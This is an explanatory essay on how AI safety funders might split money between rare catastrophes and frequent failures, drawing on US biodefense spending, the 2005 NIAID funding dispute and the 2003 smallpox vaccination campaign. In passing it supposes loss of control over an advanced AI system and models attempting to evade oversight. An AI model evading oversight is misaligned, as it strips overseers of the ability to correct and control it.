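# What US biodefense spending teaches about dividing AI safety money between rare catastrophes and frequent failures

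## Dividing a safety budget between rare catastrophes and frequent failures

A funder that wants to prevent several kinds of harm usually has to divide one budget among them, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. An engineered pandemic may never occur but could kill millions of people, while ordinary infections kill people every week. Funders of AI safety face a similar choice. People may never lose control of an advanced AI system, though the losses could be enormous if they did, while AI-assisted fraud and faulty AI answers are already routine.

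A *rare catastrophe* is unlikely in any given year but would cause very large losses. A *frequent failure* happens often and does small or moderate harm each time. The United States has a long public record of dividing money between the two. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the federal government spent tens of billions of dollars on biodefense, its work against biological attack. Critics objected that ordinary disease and basic public health mattered more. AI safety funders, whose budgets have grown several-fold since 2024, now face a similar argument.

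### Basic terms

A *threat type* is a class of harm with its own cause and remedies, distinct enough to have its own line in a budget. Anthrax and influenza are separate threat types, since an anthrax vaccine doesn't protect against influenza. In AI, fraud with cloned voices and loss of control over an AI system are separate threat types. A bank may stop the fraud by calling customers back before moving their money, but those calls don't help prevent loss of control.

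*Expected loss* is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. It allows rare disasters and common nuisances to be compared on one scale. In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017) applied it to influenza. They cite an estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015, and that the world should expect one every 100 to 200 years. That averages to between about 100,000 and 330,000 deaths a year. Summing over pandemics of every severity, they reached about 720,000 expected deaths a year, most of them from rare, severe events. Expected loss is easier to calculate for a frequent AI failure. If a billing assistant wrongly charges a thousand customers $50 each week, the expected loss is $50,000 a week, which the company can check against its own books. Loss of control has no comparable record, so the estimate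 depends heavily on the probability that the analyst assumes.

*Salience* is how readily a threat comes to mind, which can differ from how likely or how large it is. Fan and colleagues give the example of malaria, which politicians and funders notice less as control programs succeed and cases become rarer, and some governments may have cut their programs too early. In AI, one widely shared fake video of a politician may come to mind sooner than thousands of small frauds with no footage to share.

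*All-hazards work* is spending that helps against several threat types at once. One example is the federal Public Health Emergency Preparedness program, which gave states and other jurisdictions $654 million in fiscal year 2024. According to *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, jurisdictions used this money during the Covid-19 pandemic for laboratories, disease surveillance and salaries. An AI counterpart would be an incident-reporting system that covers fraud, faulty answers and attempts by a model to evade oversight.

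*Threat-specific work* helps against only one named threat. An anthrax vaccine is the standard biological example, and a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent is an AI example. The boundary is not always sharp, because a laboratory that a state equips to detect anthrax may also be able to test for influenza, depending on its machines and staff.

*Crowding out* is the loss of money, staff or attention in one area because another area has grown. Undark's *Preparedness Spending Exploded After 9/11. Is That Helping Now?* cites the public health director of New Haven, Connecticut, who said in 2004 that bioterrorism preparedness took 70 to 80 percent of his time. He would rather have worked on chronic and infectious disease. An AI company would do something similar if it moved its fraud testers to tests for weapons knowledge without replacing them. Crowding out is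 hard to prove from budgets alone. Many states cut their public health budgets in the early 2000s. Undark found at least one case in which lawmakers did so because they expected new federal money to fill the gap, but the recession would have forced some of the states' cuts anyway.

### Why total expected loss does not settle the division

Pandemic influenza causes an expected 720,000 deaths a year, and malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. A funder who divided money in proportion to expected deaths would give slightly more than half to pandemic influenza, but these totals don't show what the money would do. For malaria, the funder can at least estimate how many children the money would cover. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) cites estimates from five African countries that a season of preventive medicine costs $5 to $6.50 per child, so a million dollars would cover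 roughly 150,000 to 200,000 children. It is much harder to estimate how many deaths another million dollars of pandemic planning would prevent.

The funder needs to know the *marginal value* of each option, which is the harm that the next dollar would prevent, not the average dollar. Donaldson and Mitton (2020), in *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown*, explain the idea with a health system that can fund a mix of heart operations and hip replacements. Doctors treat the patients with the most to gain first, so each patient added to the heart program gains a little less than the last, while each further cut to the hip program takes away an operation that mattered more. Managers should move money toward hearts only until another dollar would do equal good in either program.

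The same pattern is plausible in safety work. A state's first laboratory able to identify anthrax is worth far more than its tenth. The first team to test a new AI model for dangerous chemistry knowledge will probably find the worst gaps, and a fifth team will mostly find them again. The value of the next dollar therefore depends on what others have already spent, and their spending can be far out of proportion to the size of the problem. According to figures that Oehlsen reproduces, HIV/AIDS and lead exposure each kill about 0.9 million people a year, but philanthropists and aid agencies spend about $10 billion a year on HIV/AIDS and $10–15 million on lead.

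Some problems are neglected because nobody knows how to solve them, so even a gap that large does not prove that the next dollar should go to lead. The case for lead also rests on evidence that lead exposure can be reduced. In Bangladesh, for example, suppliers used to brighten turmeric with lead chromate. Researchers and the government tested market samples, pressed suppliers to comply and fined offenders, and the share of contaminated samples fell from 47 percent in 2019 to zero in 2021.

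Marginal cost-effectiveness is the right basis for the final ranking of grants, but the total burden of a disease helps a funder decide which grants to examine in the first place. It also limits how much good a program can do, since no program can prevent more harm than the threat would have caused. Some health economists conclude that total burden is irrelevant to setting priorities and that funders need only marginal cost-effectiveness. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* reports this view and responds that it has little credibility among policy makers, who want to know what is making people ill and why.

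Marginal reasoning fails for very large projects. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) imagine two disasters, each of which would halve a society's future consumption. The society would give up 40 percent of its consumption to avert either one, and averting either one costs 35 percent. Each project alone passes a cost-benefit test. Yet paying for both leaves people worse off than paying for one, because people who have already given up 35 percent of their consumption feel any further sacrifice much more. Philanthropic budgets are far too small for this to matter, as was US biodefense spending, at billions of dollars a year in an economy of many trillions. Decisions on that scale should still be based on what the next dollar would achieve.

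### How likely, how treatable, and who else is paying

People who disagree about priorities often conflate three questions: how likely a threat is, how much money would help, and who else is already funding work on it. Oehlsen, writing as a managing director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes a similar checklist of importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance covers how many people a problem affects and how badly, so it includes a threat's size as well as its likelihood. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed the checklist around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy.

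Past influenza pandemics give some basis for estimating how likely another one is. Fan and colleagues drew on six pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of the world's population, and on an insurance model that put the yearly risk of an outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 percent. They still call their estimates "relatively crude". There is much less data on bioterrorism. Undark lists only two attacks in modern American history. A catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened. Frequent failures are easy to count because hospitals, banks and software companies can log them as they happen.

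Even a good estimate of how likely a harm is doesn't show whether spending would reduce it. Oehlsen calls tractability the hardest criterion to judge in a new field and finds that many causes fall in a vague middle range. Tractability can be unclear even for an established program. The federal health department lists 15 public health and four health care capabilities that states and cities need in an emergency, such as laboratory testing at scale. GAO found in 2026 that the department neither collects nor analyzes information on whether states and cities have these capabilities. Federal officials therefore have little basis for saying what additional funding would achieve, even after more than two decades of preparedness grants.

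Who else is paying matters most to a private funder, whose grants may be tiny beside a government's. CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that federal agencies that prepare for health emergencies have asked for $53.5 billion over fiscal years 2027 to 2029. If funding stays flat, they will get $20 billion. A foundation with $10 million will hardly change either total, so it has to look for work that the agencies leave out. In AI, companies have a commercial reason to fix errors that annoy paying customers. They have less reason to pay for protection against losses that would fall mostly on everyone else. This is an argument for spending charitable money on rare catastrophes, but an incomplete one, because frequent failures such as AI-assisted fraud also often harm people who are not the AI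 company's customers.

It is also disputed whether crowded fields offer worse returns. The essay *Against neglectedness* points out that the usual argument assumes each new hire is as competent as the ones before. If later recruits are better, or if early work builds tools that later work needs, the next dollar could do more good than the last. That seems more likely in a young field than in an old one, so a funder should treat a lack of other money as a clue that its own would do more good, and check this against actual projects.

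### Why American biodefense is a useful record

US biodefense spending is worth studying partly because it rose suddenly. Undark reports that President George W. Bush approved $2.8 billion in January 2002, a few months after the attacks, and cites an estimate of more than $61 billion over the following decade. Much of the money went to named threats such as anthrax and smallpox, so one can ask what became of each purchase. The budgets were also public, though scattered. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) estimates the total at $12.9 billion for fiscal year 2017 and notes that neither Congress nor the White House budget office officially tracked it. It estimates that about 13 percent of that was for bioterrorism and 10 percent for pandemic influenza and emerging diseases, while more than half was for broad preparedness and prevention.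 The 2020 pandemic then tested the whole arrangement. AI safety differs in important ways, including that private donors and companies pay for much of it, but it has no spending record of comparable length.

US biodefense mostly involves a few agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal medical response to emergencies. Within HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) works on outbreaks and runs the preparedness grants to health departments. It also works on injury, disability and environmental hazards (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for medical research, and its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) has been the main center for biodefense science. Another HHS office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, funds hospital preparedness. The Department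 of Homeland Security (DHS) handles much of the civilian security side. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, Callahan (2024) told a House subcommittee about the DHS office she led and its work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That office no longer exists, and its staff and money have gone to other parts of the department, according to *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a chemical security blog (Coyle, 2026).

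Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, complains that people use "biodefense" mainly for health surveillance and medical countermeasures, which are the drugs, vaccines, tests and devices that a government develops or buys for a health emergency. He prefers "biopreparedness" for the full range of government work on biological threats.

The debate over priorities has resumed at NIAID, which is now moving money toward frequent harms. In January 2026 it announced that it would concentrate on infectious diseases that Americans currently face and on immunology and allergy. At the time, about a third of its $6.6 billion budget funded work on emerging infections and biodefense, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and two NIAID officials defended the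 change by citing the burden of common infections and the institute's failure to prevent the Covid-19 pandemic. Among the critics, Nahid Bhadelia of Boston University said the institute's earlier research had helped produce Covid-19 vaccines in record time, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said few other American agencies could pay for such basic research.

The institute's leaders based their case mainly on the size of today's burden and on past results, while the critics relied mainly on other past results and the lack of another funder. None of these arguments is an estimate of what an additional dollar would prevent in either field. Some of the work may continue under a different funder. The Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with NIH, from September 2026, lets NIH transfer money to the military, which will award contracts for countermeasures against pandemic influenza,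 emerging diseases and deliberate attack.

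## The anthrax letters and the research budget, 2001 to 2005

NIAID's large biodefense program dates from the autumn of 2001. One week after the attacks of September 11, someone began mailing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. Investigators recovered four letters, all postmarked Trenton, New Jersey. The first two went to the television anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post. Two more went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy three weeks later. Five people died and at least 17 others fell ill.

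Leonard Cole of Rutgers University reviewed the episode ten years later for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Early diagnoses and laboratory tests were wrong, so doctors did not confirm a case until October 4, when nine people already had anthrax. At least 30,000 people needed preventive antibiotics, and spores leaking from the envelopes contaminated scores of buildings. In 2008 the FBI said the sender was Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax for decades at the Army's biodefense institute. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so no court has ruled on the evidence.

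### What the government spent

The government kept no official total for biodefense, so the usual figures come from outside analysts who added up each department's budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* includes military programs and one-time payments to the Postal Service. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson 2013) excludes the Postal Service and any military program with no civilian use. The table gives both counts in billions of dollars. Its middle column subtracts Defense Department and Postal Service funding from the first count, leaving a rough yearly series for civilian agencies.

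| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation | Same count without Defense and Postal Service | Sell and Watson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.3 | 0.4 | |
| 2002 | 5.0 | 3.3 | |
| 2003 | 5.6 | 4.6 | |
| 2004 | 7.2 | 6.0 | |
| 2005 | 9.5 | 7.7 | |
| *2001–2005* | *28.6* | *21.9* | *24.4* |
| 2006 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 2007 (estimate in the first count) | 6.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 2008 (request in the first count) | 6.8 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
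| 2009 | | | 8.2 |
| 2010 | | | 5.7 |
| 2011 | | | 5.7 |

Civilian spending rose from about $0.4 billion in fiscal year 2001 to $7.7 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure exaggerates that year's increase because it includes $2.5 billion for Project BioShield, a fund for buying medical countermeasures over several years. Another BioShield payment explains the jump in 2009. Sell and Watson's figures for 2001 to 2011 add up to $60.7 billion, which is close to the $60 billion that Cole and others give for the first decade.

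The two counts for 2001 to 2005 differ by $4.2 billion, so critics and defenders of the spending can each cite a respectable source for the total that suits them. The Center counted about $3.0 billion more for the Defense Department, plus $1.3 billion for the Postal Service. Both counts leave out money meant only for pandemic influenza, which the Center put at nearly $8 billion, and general emergency programs whose stated aims don't refer to biological attack.

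People also confuse total biodefense spending with the part that went to research. Sell and Watson count about $41 billion for all civilian biodefense through 2008, but Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* describes $41 billion as research funds. The Center put research at about $20 billion over the same years, including military research and new laboratories. NIH programs received $9.3 billion of that, and scientists argued mostly about the NIH money.

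### NIAID's biodefense budget and its other research

NIAID's question-and-answer document *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (March 2005) compares the institute's biodefense budget with the rest of its research budget, year by year. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense | NIAID other research | Growth of NIAID other research | Growth of all NIH research outside biodefense |
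|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | | |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 14.6% | 15.1% |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 7.7% | 11.4% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 4.1% | 1.8% |

Biodefense rose from 2 percent of the institute's budget in 2001 to 39 percent in 2004. The 2003 figure omits $371 million for biodefense buildings, which Congress put in a separate NIH account. Adding it gives the $1.5 billion that both sides argued about.

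NIAID's other research grew by 27 percent between 2001 and 2004, almost exactly as fast as NIH research outside biodefense. If biodefense had been taking money from NIAID's other research, that research should have fallen behind the rest of NIH, and on these figures it didn't.

But "other research" is a broad category. NIAID's *FY 2005 Budget* lists AIDS, asthma, allergy, organ transplantation and autoimmune disease among the institute's subjects, besides ordinary infections. Total spending on these could rise while basic research on bacteria declined, and the protesters were mainly bacteriologists.

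### The open letter of March 2005

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers, organized a letter to the NIH director, Elias Zerhouni, that 758 microbiologists signed. *Science* printed it on March 4, 2005. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, all the signers had either received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology or served on the committees that award them.

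Ebright used CRISP, a public database of NIH grants, to compare grants from fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with those from fiscal year 2001 to January 2005. *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues, 2005) reported that grants mentioning the government's priority bioweapons agents, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, had risen from 33 to 497. Grants on model microorganisms, the well-understood laboratory species that biologists use to learn how bacteria work in general, had fallen 41 percent, from 490 to 289. Grants on other disease-causing microbes had fallen 27 percent, from 627 to 457. The letter called this a "misdirection of NIH priorities" and asked Zerhouni to correct it.

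These are counts of grants, not dollars. California Healthline reported a fifteenfold rise in federal funds for research on rare bacteria such as anthrax, but that figure could not have come from CRISP, which has no financial data. The total for the three categories rose from 1,150 grants to 1,243, so we can't tell from Ebright's figures whether NIH moved grants from ordinary bacteria to anthrax or added anthrax grants while ordinary ones declined for some other reason.

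The signers also worried about careers. Carol Gross of the University of California, San Francisco, who studies how *E. coli* controls its genes, told UCSF that she had kept her own grants but that many excellent scientists had not. She thought the new money gave both established and young researchers a misguided reason to switch to studying bioweapons agents.

### NIAID's objections to the count

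NIAID replied within two weeks. One objection was that Ebright had compared a five-year period with a later one of four years and four months, which made the later totals look too small. This is correct, but the mismatch explains only part of the declines. If NIH had kept making awards at the same pace for another eight months, grants on model microorganisms would have fallen by about 32 percent instead of 41, and grants on other disease-causing microbes by about 16 percent instead of 27.

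NIAID also criticized the use of CRISP because a text search finds every abstract that mentions a disease, including those of projects on something else. "Plague", for example, appears in more abstracts than there are grants to study the plague bacterium. After 2001, researchers had an incentive to mention anthrax in applications about bacteria in general, so some of the rise from 33 to 497 may come from a change in wording. But NIAID's own records also show a large increase, from 95 biodefense research project grants in 2001 to 741 in 2004.

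The most serious objection was that Ebright had counted grants from only four study sections, the panels of outside scientists that review applications to NIH. According to NIAID, 21 panels reviewed successful applications in bacterial physiology in 2000 and 30 did in 2004, so grants could disappear from Ebright's four simply because NIH had sent the applications to other panels. NIAID said its grants in the field had increased significantly across all the panels once the biodefense money arrived.

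Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of NIH's own staff scientists sent Zerhouni a second protest letter that month about the agency's priorities. Unlike the first letter, it did not tie the loss of funding to biodefense. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organizers of both letters. For a meeting on May 3, NIH (2005) prepared slides with award counts for the disputed panels, which allow a better test of both sides' claims.

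The four standing panels had recommended 222 of the grants that NIH awarded in 2000 and only 119 of those it awarded in 2004, a fall of 46 percent. But NIH had also been sending more of the standing panels' applications to temporary special panels. When grants recommended by the special panels are included, awards fell 12 percent, from 276 to 242. So NIAID was right that the choice of panels mattered a great deal, although awards still declined when both kinds were counted.

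The timing and location of that decline don't fit the letter's explanation very well. Awards through these panels peaked at 341 in 2003, the first year of large biodefense funding, and dropped the year after. The panels on microbial physiology and genetics, which covered much of the basic work the signers cared about, accounted for nearly all of the net loss between 2000 and 2004. Their awards fell from 119 to 86. Most of that loss was outside NIAID, including 18 awards at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences. NIAID's awards through the two groups of panels fell only slightly, from 158 to 154.

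NIH gave a plausible alternative explanation, that new grants had fallen across the agency because a five-year doubling of its budget had ended. Applications to the disputed panels rose from 876 to 982 while awards fell, so the success rate dropped from about 32 percent to 25 percent. Bacteriologists would have found it harder to get a grant in 2004 than in 2000 whether or not biodefense was the cause.

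However, the slides don't settle the matter, because they don't separate biodefense from other awards within these panels. Even if the total number of awards hardly changed, NIAID could have given more of them for work on anthrax and plague, leaving fewer for everything else. Ebright's complaint could therefore be right about the mix of research.

### Biodefense money for ordinary disease

NIAID also argued in its defense that biodefense money paid for research on common infections. Its list of priority pathogens had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis, *Salmonella* and *Listeria*. The open letter had listed tuberculosis, salmonellosis and shigellosis as diseases of high public health importance, and biodefense funds supported work on all three. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's outside grants and contracts grew by 105 percent for tuberculosis, 270 percent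 for *Salmonella* and 560 percent for *Shigella*.

These increases weaken the claim that the institute had abandoned everyday disease, but they are hard to interpret. NIAID gave percentages without dollar amounts, and a 560 percent rise may be a small sum if the starting budget was tiny. NIAID also attributed the growth partly to the doubling of the NIH budget. NIAID's total budget grew by 133 percent over the same four years, so tuberculosis funding grew more slowly than the institute as a whole, and malaria funding, at 40 percent, grew much more slowly.

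The reply is weakest on model microorganisms. NIAID correctly argued that studies of dangerous bacteria reveal features that many bacteria share, such as how they move molecules across their membranes. But this does not show that studying those features in an anthrax strain is as productive as studying them in harmless *E. coli*, which is far easier to work with. Biologists choose model species mainly because the experiments are quick and cheap.

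### Money taken, money never offered and people who moved

The word "diversion" covered three different complaints in 2005. An agency can take money from existing research. Congress can fund biodefense with money it would otherwise have given to other research. Scientists can leave a field even if its budget is intact. All three could count as crowding out, but each needs different evidence.

NIAID took money from other research at least once. In 2003 the White House budget office told it to pay for the advanced development of a new anthrax vaccine and about 25 million doses. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, had arranged for an extra $250 million in the budget request. Congress removed the money because it thought NIH should not be buying medicines, but the instruction stayed in place. Fauci called this "an unfunded mandate".

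NIAID settled on a cost of $233 million over two years. In the first year, half the money came from biodefense and half from AIDS and other research. To free up the money, the institute shortened the grants it funded that year by six months, so a five-year award lasted four and a half years. The cut also affected biodefense researchers, including Alex Strongin, whose team was developing drugs against anthrax toxin.

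AIDS researchers were especially angry, and two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Jeff Bingaman, asked their colleagues to reverse the decision. Infection Control Today reported that the 2003 share would be $145 million, with a quarter from AIDS research and a quarter from other research outside biodefense. Together, those two quarters were about $73 million, or 3 percent of NIAID's non-biodefense research budget that year. The amount was modest, and Fauci planned to take all of the second year's cost from biodefense. Still, NIAID was wrong to write in March 2005 that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other important infectious disease research. Less than two years earlier, it had diverted money from that research because an urgent purchase came without its own funding.

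There is less evidence about scientists who changed fields. Ebright counted grants, not people, and NIAID gave no figures on careers. Alfred Sommer, then dean of public health at Johns Hopkins, told Birmingham that the money would attract many people who would contribute little, along with some bright ones who would stay. NIAID saw no loss in scientists changing fields, because a microbiologist who moved to anthrax would still add to knowledge of infection. It noted that influenza researchers had been able to switch quickly to SARS, the new respiratory disease that spread in 2003.

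By 2004, switching to biodefense barely improved an applicant's chances of funding, as NIAID funded 25.9 percent of biodefense applications and 23.5 percent of the others. The incentive to switch may have been stronger in 2002 and 2003, when the institute was building the field from almost nothing. Even then, experience did not guarantee a grant. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of two researchers in the country known to have worked on true smallpox protein before the attacks, had her application rejected.

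### What would have happened to the $1.5 billion

NIAID responded to the letter mainly by arguing that the biodefense money was new, and that without it NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003. The institute said the administration had already decided to spend the money on biodefense research and had only to choose whether NIH, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would get it. On this account, the realistic alternative to a university anthrax grant was a military anthrax contract, and microbiologists were better off with NIAID in charge.

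Scientific American found some support for this. A scientist who asked not to be named said that Fauci had accepted an ambitious goal from the White House in order to keep the work away from the other two departments. This is one person's secondhand account, but it agrees with what NIAID said openly. The goal was to have a vaccine and drugs for each of about two dozen bioweapons diseases within ten years. Six years later, no manufacturer was producing any of these vaccines or drugs commercially.

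The budget history supports the critics better than their grant counts did. President Bush's 2003 request of about $27.3 billion for NIH was enough to complete the promised doubling of its budget, but that total included biodefense. According to Treatment Action Group's *To Double or Not to Double*, 95 percent of the new bioterrorism money in the request was for NIAID. Outside biodefense, NIH had $25.0 billion that year. If Congress had completed the doubling without an anthrax scare, ordinary research might have received about $2 billion more. Budget tables would not show that loss, because scientists never received the money.

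No one knows whether Congress would have kept the promise. The economy was weak and the government had new wars and security programs to pay for, so NIAID's version seems more likely to be true of most of the $1.5 billion. Some of it could well have gone to general research. Looking at the wider budget, Cole similarly found no clear reason to think that cutting biodefense would have meant more money for public health or basic science. He also cites a 2005 assessment in *Science* that biodefense seemed to have helped other research, but that the numbers were too "convoluted" for a firm conclusion.

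Even if all the biodefense money was new to NIAID, taxpayers still had to provide it. The institute's other programs kept growing, which shows that biodefense did little damage to them, but not that anthrax research was the best use of another $1.5 billion. Neither the 758 signers nor NIAID estimated what the same money could have achieved elsewhere.

### Programs with more than one purpose

Sell and Watson later tried to measure how much biodefense spending also served other ends by sorting programs into two groups. Biodefense-only programs deal entirely with deliberate biological threats to civilians. One is BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect an attack. Multi-purpose programs have at least one major element aimed at biodefense but also have goals in science, health care, public health or security. Their example is the federal program that prepares hospitals for a surge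 of patients from any cause.

Of the $6.69 billion budgeted for fiscal year 2014, 12 percent was classed as biodefense-only and 88 percent as multi-purpose. Franco and Sell had found 10 and 90 percent for 2012 in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2011-FY2012*. Defenders of biodefense spending often use such figures to answer the charge that the money went to exotic threats.

From 2001 to 2005, biodefense-only programs received 26 percent of the total in Sell and Watson's tables, mainly because of BioShield. Over the longer period from 2001 to 2011, they received about $12 billion of the $60.7 billion, or 20 percent. So a critic writing in 2005 was describing a more specialized program than the one that existed in 2014.

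The labels also depend on how finely an analyst divides the budget. Sell and Watson treat NIAID's biodefense research as a single multi-purpose program because it supports basic immunology and studies of infection as well as countermeasures, and they list no NIH money as biodefense-only from 2006 onward. Yet NIAID was still paying for work on anthrax and smallpox, which would count as biodefense-only if it had its own budget line. Under an all-or-nothing label, a program that spends 5 percent of its money on ordinary disease gets the same classification as one that spends 60 percent.

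Listing a second purpose for a program also doesn't guarantee that the program serves it. A hospital exercise for an anthrax attack may teach the staff how to handle a bad influenza season, or it may teach them mostly about anthrax. To find out, someone would have to examine what the staff did differently in the next influenza season, but Sell and Watson worked from budget documents and conversations with agencies. Their 88 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of the money that could have helped with something else.

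Later work changed the categories again. Watson and Watson estimated $12.9 billion for fiscal year 2017, nearly twice the 2014 biodefense total, but their figure covers "health security", a much broader category. About 20 percent of it was for nuclear and radiological threats and 3 percent for chemical ones. The 13 percent for bioterrorism comes to about $1.7 billion, or twice the biodefense-only figure for 2014. That difference is weak evidence of growth, because Watson and Watson grouped programs by threat, while Sell and Watson had grouped them by number of purposes. Watson and Watson expected health security funding, as they measured it, to fall by almost $800 million in fiscal year 2017.

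## Smallpox vaccination and the grants to health departments

In 2002 state and local health departments began receiving federal preparedness grants that could pay for many kinds of outbreak work. Later that year, the government told them to use that money to vaccinate health workers against smallpox. The United States had stopped routine smallpox vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Officially, only two laboratories still held the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia.

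### The intelligence and the targets

President Bush announced the smallpox vaccination campaign on December 13, 2002. He said the government had no information that an attack was imminent but that it was prudent to prepare. The fear was that other countries had kept secret stocks of the virus. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), by an Institute of Medicine committee that CDC asked to follow the campaign, cites press reports from November 2002 of an intelligence review that named Iraq, North Korea, Russia and France as possible holders. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found the evidence on Iraq weak, and a CIA report found no direct evidence that Iraq had kept or acquired the virus.

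Preparation was reasonable despite the weak intelligence. Smallpox is contagious and kills about 30 percent of those who catch it. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning*, which argued for voluntary vaccination, pointed out that the 42 percent of Americans under 30 had probably never had the vaccine. PBS (2003) reported that CDC's director, Julie Gerberding, described the campaign as a matter of national defense as well as public health. The vaccine's known risk was also small. GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) gives a historical rate of one or two deaths per million first-time recipients, so vaccinating 500,000 people would be expected to kill at most one.

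But the vaccine also works after exposure. CDC said that vaccination within three days prevents the disease or makes it much milder in most people. The main added benefit of vaccinating health workers in advance was therefore that they could start treating patients and vaccinating others at once. The Institute of Medicine committee knew of no evidence that the government had carefully compared this benefit with the alternatives.

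The size of the campaign had little analysis behind it either. In June 2002 CDC's outside vaccine advisers recommended vaccinating up to 20,000 people, mostly staff at designated smallpox hospitals. In October they raised the number to 500,000, because patients would go to the nearest emergency room and few hospitals would want the designation. Their chairman called this a "back-of-the-envelope" figure, based on about 100 people at each of roughly 5,100 hospitals. The administration adopted it as a first phase, planned to take 30 days. Without a recommendation from the advisers, it then added a second phase for up to 10 million health workers, police and firefighters, and a third for members of the public who insisted on the vaccine.

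Vaccination began on January 24, 2003, with four doctors in Connecticut.

| Date | Civilians vaccinated so far | Share of the 500,000 target |
|---|---|---|
| January 24, 2003 | 4 | less than 0.1% |
| February 21, 2003 | 7,354 | 1.5% |
| April 4, 2003 | 31,297 | 6.3% |
| July 25, 2003 | 38,004 | 7.6% |
| July 31, 2004 | 39,579 | 7.9% |

### Why volunteers stayed away

In two surveys in late 2002, 61 and 73 percent of respondents, most of them emergency department staff, said they were willing to take the vaccine. Many health workers, or their hospitals, changed their minds once they looked at the terms. CDC expected about a third of recipients to have reactions that might keep them out of work for a day or more, and the campaign started without a federal plan to compensate anyone the vaccine harmed. Congress passed one in April, three months later. The vaccine also contains a live virus that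 can spread to other people, so hospitals worried about patients with weak immune systems.

The government also did not explain why vaccination was urgent if no attack was imminent. The Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program* treats this as the central failure. It describes a university health system that decided to vaccinate only if a case appeared anywhere in the world, if the government reported a serious risk, or if someone found the virus outside the two official laboratories. This policy was sensible for a health system without access to secret intelligence.

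The campaign was already slow when reports of heart problems emerged at the end of March. Weekly vaccinations then fell from between 3,000 and 5,000 to below 1,500, and to a few hundred by the end of April. Safety fears may not account for the whole decline, because President Bush declared major combat in Iraq over at about the same time and no smallpox had appeared there. In June the vaccine advisers recommended against going beyond the first phase.

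Published counts of the injuries differ. A CDC table for 2003, reproduced by the Institute of Medicine, lists 48 cases of selected complications among civilians, including 21 suspected or probable cases of heart inflammation and one of brain inflammation. Most of the others were infections with the vaccine virus away from the vaccination site. Undark, citing the CDC, reports 97 severe complications. The larger number probably includes other serious illnesses that doctors reported after vaccination, which the vaccine may not have caused.

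Three recipients, two civilian women and a man in the military's separate program, died of heart attacks within weeks of vaccination. All three had heart disease or risk factors for it, and later study found no more heart attacks among recipients than one would expect in a group that size. But the military recorded 72 cases of heart inflammation among the about 581,000 people it had vaccinated by February 2004, and judged that the vaccine was probably responsible. Doctors had not listed heart inflammation among the vaccine's expected complications.

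### The cost in staff time

Gerberding told Congress that giving the vaccine would cost about $13 a person. The national associations of state and local health officials reported averages of $265 and $204, which also covered planning, training, screening and follow-up. At those averages, vaccinating the roughly 416,000 people in the states' plans would have cost $85 million to $110 million, or about a tenth of the main preparedness grant for 2002.

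CDC had told the states to pay for the campaign from that grant, but by March 2003 they had committed all but an average of 7 percent of it. Congress then appropriated $100 million for the campaign. HHS announced the money in May, when vaccination had almost stopped. One local official testified that the money came too late for her agency, which had already cut other work.

By then, nurses and epidemiologists had spent months on smallpox. In a March 2003 survey that GAO cites, 79 percent of responding local health agencies said smallpox work was hurting their other preparations for bioterrorism. About 53 percent said they had diverted resources from services such as childhood immunization to smallpox and other bioterrorism work. The Institute of Medicine reported that some departments delayed children's vaccinations or canceled family planning clinics, and others cut tobacco control or services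 for mothers and infants. One county fought a tuberculosis outbreak while budget cuts and the smallpox campaign strained its staff.

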